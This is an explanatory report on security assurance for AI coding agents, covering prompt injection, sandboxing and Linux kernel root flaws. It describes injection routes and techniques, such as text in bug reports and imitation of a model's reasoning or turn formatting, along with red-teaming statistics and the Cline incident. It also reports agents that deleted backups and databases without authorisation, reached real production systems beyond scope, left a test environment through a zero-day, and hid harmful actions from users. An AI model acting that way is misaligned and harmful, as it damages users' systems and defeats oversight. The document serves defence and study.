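# Security assurance for AI agent deployments: preparing infrastructure for kernel vulnerabilities and injected instructions

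## What has to be secured when an organisation runs AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads text, requests an action and reads the result. The actions are carried out through tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a web browser or an internal company service. Organisations use agents to write and test software, among other things, and a coding agent does this by running code on a real machine. Securing such a deployment means protecting that machine, the passwords and services the agent can reach, and everyone who later uses what the agent produced.

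Text that an AI agent reads can contain instructions from a stranger, and the model may follow them. The kernel, the core of the operating system, confines the code that the agent runs, but kernels have flaws. Security assurance means showing, by argument and evidence, that a deployment stays within stated limits despite injected instructions and kernel flaws.

### How text becomes a command

A language model on its own only produces text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) divides a coding agent into the model, its tools and a harness, an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop and carries out what it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer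 or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

*ParseGap* (2026) examined eight production coding agents in November 2026, and all eight passed approved command text to an ordinary system shell, which can start any program the agent's account is permitted to run. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that coding agents routinely use the shell to run code they have just written, run test suites and install packages. Package installation deserves particular attention because it often runs the package author's code before any of it reaches the model.

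Command output goes into the same prompt as the user's request but doesn't deserve the same trust. *Authority Is Not a String* treats the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the user's private settings as trusted. It treats file contents, command output and any project settings that a contributor can edit as untrusted. Codex gives each item in the prompt a role that indicates how much weight the item should have, but the model isn't guaranteed to follow it. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, explains that this is because the model processes a web page and a user's instruction as the same kind of token, and nothing in its architecture separates instructions from information the agent has found.

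Older software, such as a web application, resists malicious database commands by keeping code and data strictly apart. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents blur this separation because plain text now influences which tools run. The paper is the AI company Perplexity's response to a US government request for information. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits the blurred separation by placing text in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. The injection is "indirect" when the text arrives in a document, a web page or the output of a tool.

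An agent also needs credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) to be of much use. Li and colleagues point out that desktop security gives people broad rights on the assumption that most mean well, auditing deters many of the rest, and all act fairly slowly, whereas an agent with the same rights acts at machine speed.

### A coding agent on a shared build machine

A software company might publish a code library and let anyone on the internet file a bug report. A coding agent reads each report, downloads the library and the packages it depends on, runs the code to reproduce the fault, writes a fix and proposes the change to a human reviewer. It does all this on a build machine, a server that compiles and tests code for several teams. The agent holds a token for the code repository and a key for the model provider. Other jobs on the same machine prepare customer releases and hold the credentials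 to publish them.

This arrangement is ordinary, but strangers write part of what the agent reads and some of the packages it installs, and its code runs next to work that matters much more than a bug fix.

### The kernel, root and local flaws

The agent's code can't access the disk or the network directly. To open a file or make a connection, it must make a system call to the kernel, which checks whether the program's account has permission. The kernel skips most of these checks for root, the administrator's account. A sandbox is anything that limits what a running program can see, change or contact. The common kinds differ mainly in how much they rely on the host machine's kernel. If a sandbox relies on it fully, a flaw in that kernel can also weaken the sandbox.

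A local privilege escalation is a flaw that lets code already running on a machine gain root access. One such flaw, called Copy Fail and made public on 29 April 2026, was in the interface through which programs use the Linux kernel's encryption functions. According to *Security Advisory 2026-005* (2026) from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, the flaw let an ordinary user become root on every mainstream Linux distribution whose kernel dated from between 2017 and the fix.

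For about nine years, the kernel's developers did not know about this flaw. Such a flaw is called a zero-day, and no patching policy protects against it because no patch exists. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, the finders reported the flaw privately on 23 March 2026, and developers committed a fix to the main kernel source on 1 April. Public disclosure followed four weeks later, and within 24 hours anyone could download a working exploit. No distribution had shipped a fixed kernel package when CERT-EU issued its advisory, so administrators could only disable the affected kernel module, or block sandboxes from using it, while they waited.

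The exposure window is the time from a flaw becoming public to the fix running on the last affected machine. An organisation controls part of that window but not the nine years before the flaw became public, so it needs measures other than patching to limit the damage from a zero-day.

### Why a local flaw matters more for agents

Copy Fail has a high severity score, 7.8 out of 10. It gives an attacker no access over the network, so they first need some way to run code on the machine. On many systems that is a serious obstacle, so an administrator can reasonably fix remotely exploitable flaws first.

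This obstacle is mostly absent on the build machine in the example, because the agent's ordinary work includes running code from elsewhere. Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, the discoverers' own page, ranks systems by how urgently they need the patch. It puts build servers, machines that automatically test proposed code, and agent sandboxes in the high-urgency group, and single-user laptops last. Xint Code sells vulnerability scanning, so it has some interest in making the patch seem urgent, but CERT-EU set much the same priorities, putting container hosts and automated build machines that run untrusted work first.

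An attacker can use the kernel flaw only after a malicious package reaches the agent or an injected instruction succeeds. A coding agent that runs only its own company's code, with no outside packages or public input, is therefore much less urgent to secure. Laptops rank low on the assumption that only their owners run code on them, and a coding agent weakens that assumption. But an agent that runs without a sandbox under the owner's account can already read the owner's files, so gaining root access adds relatively little.

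### From a bug report to other systems

In the example, a failure could begin when the model follows text in a stranger's bug report that reads like a maintainer's instruction. The harness runs the resulting command, which starts the stranger's code on the build machine. The sandbox then either fails because of a kernel flaw, or works as configured but permits too much, such as an open network connection, a readable credential or a folder that other jobs also use. The code then reaches the repository, the other teams' builds or the release credentials, and through those the company's customers.

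Each step depends on the one before it, so a defender can break the chain at several points. Rashidi distinguishes what a model can be persuaded to decide from what the surrounding system then allows, and notes that an injected model "gains nothing if the execution layer refuses the action". The hacking contest Pwn2Own made the same distinction in Berlin in 2026, when it added a category for coding agents. Entries had to cross a security boundary through ordinary use, and persuading a model to give a bad answer did not qualify. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three targets, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

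Nearly the whole chain happened to Cline, which makes an open-source coding tool. In December 2025 its maintainers set an agent to sort incoming bug reports, and any GitHub user could trigger it by filing one. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, showed on a copy of the repository that text in a report's title could lead the agent to run outside code. The agent's job held no release credentials, but it shared a cache (files that jobs reuse to save time) with a job that did, which made the credentials reachable. On 17 February 2026 an unknown actor used a Cline publishing token to release an unauthorised version of the company's command-line tool, which installed another agent program, OpenClaw, on users' machines.

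The AI Incident Database lists prompt injection as the reported entry method. The researcher called the bug-report agent the most obvious path but had no proof that the intruder used it. Cline said the added program was not malicious and reported finding no evidence of exposed user data. It removed the agent from the repository, stopped release jobs from reading the cache and replaced its credentials.

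The route that adnanthekhan described needs no kernel flaw or sandbox escape, because the configuration permitted every step. Other cases do depend on flaws. In July 2026, researchers showed that a kernel flaw inside the virtual machine of Anthropic's Claude Cowork, combined with an overly broad shared folder, exposed files across the user's Mac (The Next Web, *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*). In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment through a zero-day.

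### Failures without an attacker

An agent can do damage without any injected instructions. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests and counted how often they did things the user hadn't authorised. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy up a folder with five files. Two are trash, and one is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four products tested deleted the backup. Qu and colleagues also report that in 2025 an agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task, and that in 2026 a Cursor agent erased the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backup.

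Across about 7,500 runs, the rate of such actions ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the product and the model. The product mattered more than the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in one product and 27.7% in another. The lowest rates came from OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues. An agent that handles bug reports overnight has nobody to ask, so the higher rates are probably more relevant to the example. Removing a passage that spelled out the permitted scope raised the rate for Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1% on otherwise identical tasks. Writing the scope down is therefore worthwhile, but it is a weak limit because it depends on that passage staying in the prompt.

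*SNARE* (2026) found that agents overstepped in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on benign tasks. This rate does not estimate how often agents overstep in daily use, because Qu and colleagues steered each agent towards the scenarios most likely to make it overstep, planted a trap in every scenario, and turned permission gates off. The results still show that overstepping is common enough across products for an organisation to plan for it.

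More capable agents with more open-ended tasks can get much further. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models in security tests gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three real organisations. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. For most of each run, the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) detected unusual data transfers during one of its own tests, according to its *Incident Report*. Willison (2026) quotes the technical paper's count of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts, with no known harm.

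All of these models were told to break into something, unlike a bug-fixing agent, and AISI had deliberately turned safety filters off and internet access on. This limits how far the results generalise. However, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in some of the AISI runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended, which is harder to discount.

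On the build machine, the steps after the injected instruction therefore need their own defences, because even a perfect filter for malicious bug reports would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder on its own initiative.

### Installed controls and assurance

A control is a measure that reduces risk, such as a sandbox, a network rule or a procedure for replacing credentials. Assurance is justified confidence that the controls do what the organisation needs. It usually takes the form of an assurance case, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines in its glossary entry *assurance case* as a reasoned, auditable artifact that supports a top-level claim with systematic argument, underlying evidence and explicit assumptions. *Evidence of Assurance*, from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, compares a security case to a legal one because both rely heavily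 on persuasive argument but are only as credible as their evidence.

In the example, a claim might be that code started by the agent cannot read the release credentials. The argument would be that the credentials are on a different machine, that no release job reads files the agent can write, and that network rules block any connection between the two machines. The evidence would include dated records of attempts to reach the credentials by each of those routes from inside the sandbox. The assumptions would include the kernel version and harness settings in use at the time.

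Codex runs in a sandbox, but Bolin explains that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that users connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services, have to enforce their own limits, so confirming that Codex has a sandbox does not establish what those tools can reach.

Cline's case shows the same gap, with worse consequences. On 11 February 2026, six days before the unauthorised release, the company told adnanthekhan that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that the old ones no longer worked. In fact, it had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff had carried out the control but had no evidence that it had worked. One attempt to use the old token would have tested the claim. Cline had carefully audited every release since December, but the audit supported only the claim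 that nobody had yet published an unauthorised version.

Evidence can also look thorough but be incomplete. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs selected through an automated search by AI agents. In a follow-up, the company reported that in August it had found a set of transcripts the search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January.

Assumptions need the same attention. Since 2017, a Linux kernel flaw called Copy Fail had allowed ordinary accounts to gain root access. If the company had argued in early April 2026 that its build machine was safe because the kernel prevents this, it would have been wrong, although years of uneventful operation would have made the argument look sound. If the assurance case lists the kernel as an assumption, the company can at least see which claims to re-examine as soon as such a flaw becomes public.

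## Can injected instructions be kept from steering an agent?

An assurance case for the build machine needs assumptions about both the model and the kernel. Since 2025, developers have made models much harder to steer with injected instructions. In some recent tests no injections succeeded, but in others, on models of about the same age, injections succeeded in most scenarios. Much of the difference comes from how many attempts the attacker gets and how well the attacks fit the target.

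### Why a model can't just ignore instructions in data

A language model reads its prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The labels that mark where each part came from are also tokens, and the model learns how much weight to give them only in training. The kernel can refuse a program's request to open a file, but no component similarly enforces which instructions in a prompt the model may follow.

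Li and colleagues trace the problem of injected instructions back to the stored-program computer, which keeps instructions and data in the same memory, so data can end up running as code. Web applications keep the two strictly apart, but this doesn't work for agents, because an agent uses what it reads, such as a bug report, to decide what to do next. If a stranger's bug report says to run the tests with a certain option and watch them fail, a good bug-fixing agent should do so. The model therefore has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's purpose, and it will sometimes judge wrongly.

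Injected instructions have been a known problem for about as long as companies have sold access to large language models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits work from 2022 and 2023 with distinguishing indirect injection from direct injection, in which the person typing to the model attacks it.

### The routes into a coding agent

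Besides bug reports, the agent reads code comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes, all of which outside contributors can write. It also reads whatever a newly installed package prints when its tests run, and it may search the web for an error message and open a page that an attacker wrote.

Many agents also save notes for later sessions. Li and colleagues warn that injected instructions can persist in such shared state and spread from one agent to another. Instructions in a report the agent read on Monday could affect a job on Friday, even if a maintainer has since deleted it. If one agent sorts reports and passes summaries to a second agent with more permissions, the second agent receives text written by a stranger from a source it has reason to trust.

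The harness puts a description of each third-party tool into the prompt, and an altered description can lead the model to choose the wrong tool. Plugins are a greater risk because they often run with the agent's own privileges, so a malicious one can do damage without influencing the model.

A filter on incoming bug reports would therefore cover only one of several routes, and a defence has to work on everything that enters the prompt.

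### A competition with 272,000 attempts

One large public measurement of indirect injection comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan hosted in late 2025 with AISI and several AI developers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyse the data, reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models. (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) In the full paper, Dziemian and colleagues report 464 participants and 271,588 attempts after removing duplicates, of which 8,648, or about 3.2%, succeeded. An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, collected far more attacks, 1.8 million on 22 models, but did not cover coding agents.

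Each of the 41 scenarios placed an agent in the middle of an ordinary task, such as sorting email or reviewing a code change, and let the attacker write one piece of outside text. To win, the attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final message also had to hide the action from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the message.

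Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Coding agents resisted attacks best. Attacks on them succeeded 2.51% of the time, compared with 4.82% for agents that used business tools. The researchers suspect this is because their coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, were more similar to the models' safety training.

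These headline rates understate how often attackers took control, because they usually exclude attacks that worked but left a trace in the final message. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in roughly 1% to 3% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 16%. It hardly matters whether an agent that wipes a build machine mentions it afterwards, so these higher rates are more useful for planning.

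The rates are too high in another respect, because the attackers could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. This caveat applies less to an open-source project, which may publish the agent's configuration along with its code, than to a private email assistant. The researcher who examined Cline's bug-sorting agent, for instance, tested the attack on a copy of the repository.

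The techniques that worked are consistent with a missing boundary, since they imitated labels and formatting that would be useless to imitate if something enforced them. The most successful technique, which worked in 4.3% of attempts, imitated the model's own reasoning. GPT and Claude models were also relatively susceptible to text that imitated the formatting between one speaker and the next.

Successful attacks also transferred between models, though mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the follow-up set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks in that set that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An organisation that uses one model to check another should therefore expect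 that some attacks may fool both.

### Fixed attacks and trained attackers

The models in that competition are now old. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026. Developers now publish injection results when they release a model, but the meaning of those results depends heavily on the test.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's capabilities and safety tests) for Claude Fable 5.1 with two tests that give very different impressions. In the first, Gray Swan replayed 1,804 attacks collected from its competitions. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. For coding agents alone, the rate after 15 attempts was 0.3%. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The attacks were fixed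 in advance, so they could not adapt to the model.

The second test used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to improve its attacks. Shade got 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's injection detectors on, the figures fell to 2.05% and 18 scenarios.

Shade had a considerable advantage because Gray Swan had trained it on the same 40 scenarios. But that training was against earlier Claude models, and Shade ran unchanged against Fable 5.1, so an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might do even better.

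The test also measured the whole product, including its fallback model. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on this fallback. That claim can't cover the replayed attacks, because four of those five breaks were against Fable 5.1 directly. But the fallback could explain the poor coding result, since Shade had been refined against older Claude models. The result still matters to anyone deploying the product, because the fallback comes with it.

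Other developers' results are hard to compare with these. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on average, and direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in about 0.05%. Because the two rates differ so much, the direct figure is a poor guide to the risk for an agent that reads outside text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every injection test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so a model's resistance to injections doesn't show how well it refuses malicious users.

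According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that all 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment had failed. By September, however, Shade's attacks succeeded against the newer Opus 5 in 27 of 40 coding scenarios. The two coding tests may have differed in other ways, but a planner can't assume the February result holds for newer models.

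A model's attack success rate on a benchmark can change as the maintainers update the attacks. The Decoder gives Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts. In the September system card, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the comparison, Opus 5's rate was 4.8%. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. The new attacks are probably the main reason for both increases, which suggests that any published rate will soon be out of date.

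### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next, then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.1%, an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to reach the same chance. Filing a bug report is free, so neither number of attempts is much of an obstacle.

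Real attempts are not independent, and the table shows how far the Shade results depart from independence. It compares the share of scenarios that Shade broke with the share the formula predicts from the per-attempt rates Anthropic published for coding agents with extended thinking on.

| Model | Injection detectors | Success per attempt | Predicted chance of a success in 200 attempts | Scenarios broken |
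|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | off | 9.26% | almost 100% | 31 of 40 (77.5%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | on | 2.05% | 98% | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | off | 2.68% | over 99% | 27 of 40 (67.5%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | on | 0.39% | 54% | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | off | 0.3% | 45% | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | on | 0.09% | 16% | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |

The formula predicts too many broken scenarios in every row because an average rate hides large differences between scenarios. If half of all scenarios are immune and attempts on the other half succeed 2% of the time, the average is 1%, and the formula predicts that 63% of scenarios will break within 100 attempts. But attackers would break 87% of the weak half and none of the immune half, which is about 43% of all scenarios. Any such mixture makes the true figure lower than the formula's prediction. VentureBeat reports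 the same pattern for Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical desktop without safeguards. One attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, which would make success within 200 attempts practically certain, but the measured figure was 78.6%.

The average rate can understate the risk to a particular organisation, because its agent does the same few jobs every day. If one of those jobs is among the more vulnerable scenarios, the attacker's chance of success is well above what the formula gives for the average rate.

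Attackers also learn from earlier attempts, so the attempts are not independent, and this time the dependence favours the attacker. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, the attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. Finding a working attack on Opus 4.5 took around 200 attempts on average, but once an attacker has one that works half the time, four more tries give a 94% chance of at least one success. The defender may never see the failed attempts, because an attacker can rent the same model, install the same harness, practise in private and send the target only the version that works.

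Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know the target's setup and risk detection if they keep trying. This is a good reason to log suspected injections and act on them. If an attacker has to experiment on the live system and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, stopping them after ten attempts keeps their overall chance below 10%. This does little against an attacker who has already rehearsed the attack elsewhere. If the organisation runs the same agent in 50 teams, an attack that works against one probably threatens all of them on the same day.

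### Training the model

The most direct defence is to train the model on tasks that contain injected instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's request. This has clearly worked to some extent. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Their results also suggest that the training method matters more than general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 have nearly the same score on a hard science test, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against the Gemini model. The table above is consistent with this, since Sonnet 5 resisted attacks far better than the more expensive Fable 5.1.

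A model's training against injected instructions costs the user almost nothing, so a buyer should compare models on injection tests before choosing one. A model with too much of this training may ignore legitimate instructions, such as a project's notes on how to run its tests.

Training makes injected instructions less likely to succeed, but it doesn't guarantee that they will fail. Attackers in the competition also succeeded against SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist injection. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

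### Checking what goes in and what comes out

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that sorts text into categories. Anthropic runs classifiers that check tool results for likely injections before the main model acts on them. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the default permission mode adds another classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

The detectors cut Shade's success rate per attempt by 78% against Fable 5.1 and by 85% against Opus 5. The number of scenarios with at least one success fell less, by 42% and 59%, because an attacker with 200 attempts can often find a way around the detectors. Against Sonnet 5 with extended thinking off, Shade broke seven scenarios with the detectors on and four with them off. That difference is presumably noise, as a test of this size measures very low rates poorly.

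Detectors also raise false alarms, which, like attacks, become more likely over a long task. If a detector wrongly flags one tool result in 1,000, a run with 200 tool calls has an 18% chance of an unnecessary interruption. Anthropic's separate classifiers against cyberattacks give some idea of how much false alarms can hurt performance. paddo notes that they took 5.1 points off Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, in tasks unrelated to cyberattacks.

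Attackers can also adapt to a classifier. Dziemian and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Anthropic points out that an attack has to defeat both the input check and the output check, which is an advantage of having two. But if 5% of attacks pass each check, the share that passes both is 0.25% if the checks fail independently and 5% if the same attacks pass both. Finding out which figure is closer to the actual rate requires testing the two checks together.

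### Asking a person

The harness can also stop before a risky action and ask the user. In the tests of overeager agents, the product that stopped to ask had the lowest rate of unauthorised actions, though those tests didn't involve an attacker. In principle, approval is the strongest of the everyday defences, because the user knows what they asked for and injected text can't approve the action.

Reviewers read the two-hundredth request for approval less carefully than the first, and overnight there may be no reviewer. The competition's designers also chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's task, so a tired reviewer could easily approve them. For example, an agent that was sorting email marked an urgent message as read, and one that was fixing a bug added a security hole.

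Reviewing the agent's work afterwards is an even weaker safeguard. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, it also met the test for hiding it in about 24% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 53%. A user who read only the final message would have had no warning in those cases. Dziemian and colleagues consider the full logs too long and complicated for people to check effectively. Approval therefore works best for a few rare, hard-to-undo actions, such as publishing a release, where the person can inspect exactly what they are approving.

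### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

The remaining approach is to limit what a model can do if it obeys hostile text. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. The other reads the untrusted text and returns information, such as a date or an address, but cannot call tools. An ordinary program then carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of information came from, so a policy can forbid it from, for example, sending a private file to an address that came from a web page.

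Text in a bug report can then supply a false value but cannot add a step to the plan. Ordinary code provides this protection, so repeated attempts don't weaken it, provided that the code and the policy are correct. The success rates above don't apply to such designs, because the competition tested models without them. But Dziemian and colleagues conclude from their results that agents need this kind of defence in addition to better training.

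Much useful work, however, can't be planned before the agent reads untrusted text. A bug-fixing agent learns from the bug report which files to open, and from the first failed test what to try next. A plan written before seeing either would be nearly empty. One compromise is to plan only the outer steps in advance: fetching the report, producing a patch in a closed workspace, and submitting the patch only to a specified repository. Inside the workspace, the agent can choose its own actions. This keeps most of the agent's usefulness, but the protection now depends on the workspace staying closed. The patch is also derived from untrusted text, so CaMeL's separation does not stop the agent from writing a security hole into it.

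Meta's "rule of two", also from 2025, is simpler to apply. In any one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted text, it can reach sensitive data or systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. A person should supervise any agent that needs all three. The agent on the build machine has all three, since it reads strangers' reports, holds a repository token and submits changes. The company could take away the token and let a separate service submit the patch, but it would have to build and maintain that service.

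The rule depends on the organisation knowing what the agent can reach. A quick review might well have approved Cline's bug-sorting job, because the job could reach the release credentials indirectly, through a shared cache. An agent with only two of the properties can also do harm. For example, an agent with no access to anything sensitive can still write bad code that a reviewer accepts.

### The rate a planner should assume

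When deciding what an agent that reads text from strangers may access, an infrastructure planner should assume that an injection will eventually succeed.

A company can't reliably estimate its own risk of a successful injection from measured rates. Suppose a company receives 20 hostile bug reports a month and its agent follows 0.4% of them, about the rate for Opus 5 with detectors on. The formula gives a 62% chance of at least one successful injection within a year. The true chance could be much lower if the agent's particular job is hard to attack, or close to 100% if one attacker has practiced the attack beforehand. The company has no reliable way to find out which applies, and the answer may change with the next round of attacks.

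An organisation can treat every agent as hijacked and still use it, provided that the agent can't do unacceptable damage. This is practical for many jobs. For example, an agent that summarises public web pages and holds no credentials needs few changes. The agents that need larger changes are mainly those that combine strangers' text with valuable access. These changes are worth making despite the reasonable objection that most organisations are not interesting targets and the tests favour the attacker, because a mistake by these agents would do the most damage.

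A lower rate is defensible for an agent that reads only text written by the company's own staff, because few people are in a position to attack it. The lower rate is no longer defensible once someone lets the agent search the web or install an outside package.

The measured rates are still useful for choosing a model, since one that fails in 0.5% of attempts will leave the security team with fewer incidents to investigate than one that fails in 8.5%. Detectors are worth running because they also reduce incidents, and their alarms may reveal an attacker who is still experimenting. But the assurance case should not rely on low failure rates or detectors to show that the release credentials are safe. For that, the company should treat every command the bug-fixing agent runs as if a stranger had typed it on the build machine, with that machine's kernel between the stranger and everything else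 on it.

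## How many exploitable flaws does the Linux kernel contain, and how fast are they found?

Nobody knows how many exploitable flaws the Linux kernel contains, but in October 2026 it had at least several hundred. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published that November, describes a single run in which AI agents found 948 flaws that let an ordinary account become root. Only 21 of the agents' root exploits also worked in a restricted environment closer to a carefully built sandbox. The company with the build machine should therefore expect its kernel to have flaws that someone else could find this week, but it has some control over how many the agent's code can reach.

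### Why old flaws survive

The kernel has about 40 million lines of code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. Much of this code supports particular devices, file systems and network protocols, and no one person knows more than a small part of it. Developers wrote almost all of the kernel in C, which leaves programmers to keep track of memory themselves. A program in a safer language stops with an error if it goes past the end of a list, but a C program may carry on and read or overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Inside the kernel, that can include the data that keeps accounts separate.

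These mistakes are easy to make and hard to see. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes one in the kernel's file-sharing server, found with OpenAI's o3 model. One function freed memory that described the user. The code seems to rest on the assumption that later steps would either fill in a new value or not use the old one, which Heelan showed was false. A reviewer who reads one function at a time could easily miss the mistake.

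Such a mistake may cause no trouble in normal use, so it can stay in the kernel for a long time. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) reports that Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, used the company's coding agent to find several kernel flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network, including one that had been there for 23 years. Carlini said of this type of flaw, "I have never found one of these in my life before."

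The kernel also offers many features that few programs need. These features get little testing because few people use them, but an attacker's program can call them from any ordinary account. Copy Fail, the nine-year-old flaw, was in one of them, the interface to the kernel's encryption functions.

### The named flaws of 2026

Several local privilege escalations became known by name in 2026, including Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), Dirty Frag, Fragnesia and GhostLock, which had been in the kernel for about 15 years.

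A name reflects publicity more than severity, so a security team that reacts only to named flaws will miss most flaws. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian news report on the OpenAI study, links to some of the site's other kernel stories. One covers ten Linux flaws that give root access, and another covers 432 vulnerability reports and Frag Gap, another named root flaw. The linked stories also cover a remotely exploitable flaw in the kernel's TCP code and PwnEscape, a network flaw that crosses container and virtual machine boundaries.

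### What code in a sandbox can touch

An attacker can use a flaw only if their code can make the kernel run the faulty lines. The kernel's attack surface is the part of it that a program can reach. A driver normally doesn't load on a server that lacks the device, so a flaw in it is harmless there. The file-sharing flaw that Heelan found matters only on machines that run that file server.

An ordinary Linux program can make more than 300 different system calls, some of which lead into optional features such as unusual network protocols. Common container software blocks only a few dozen of these calls by default. A container on the build machine would therefore hide other teams' files from the agent's code but still let that code make most system calls.

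Some settings change the attack surface considerably. User namespaces, for example, let an ordinary program act as root inside its own environment. They allow containers to run without administrator rights, but they also expose kernel code, such as the code for configuring networks, that only the real administrator could otherwise use. An organisation can turn user namespaces off for its sandboxes, though this breaks some legitimate software, including browsers that use them for their own protection.

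So the number of flaws in the kernel can be very different from the number open to an agent. OpenAI's study gives some idea of both.

### How OpenAI's agents searched the kernel

Until recently, AI models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic wrote in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate near 0% at developing exploits on its own. The model produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts on flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

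Maintainers spend time checking suspected flaws, many of which are false alarms. A working exploit shows that a flaw is real. OpenAI built its system around this test, with different agents for each stage. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) outlines the stages, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (gagarin0, 2026) gives the numbers for most of them.

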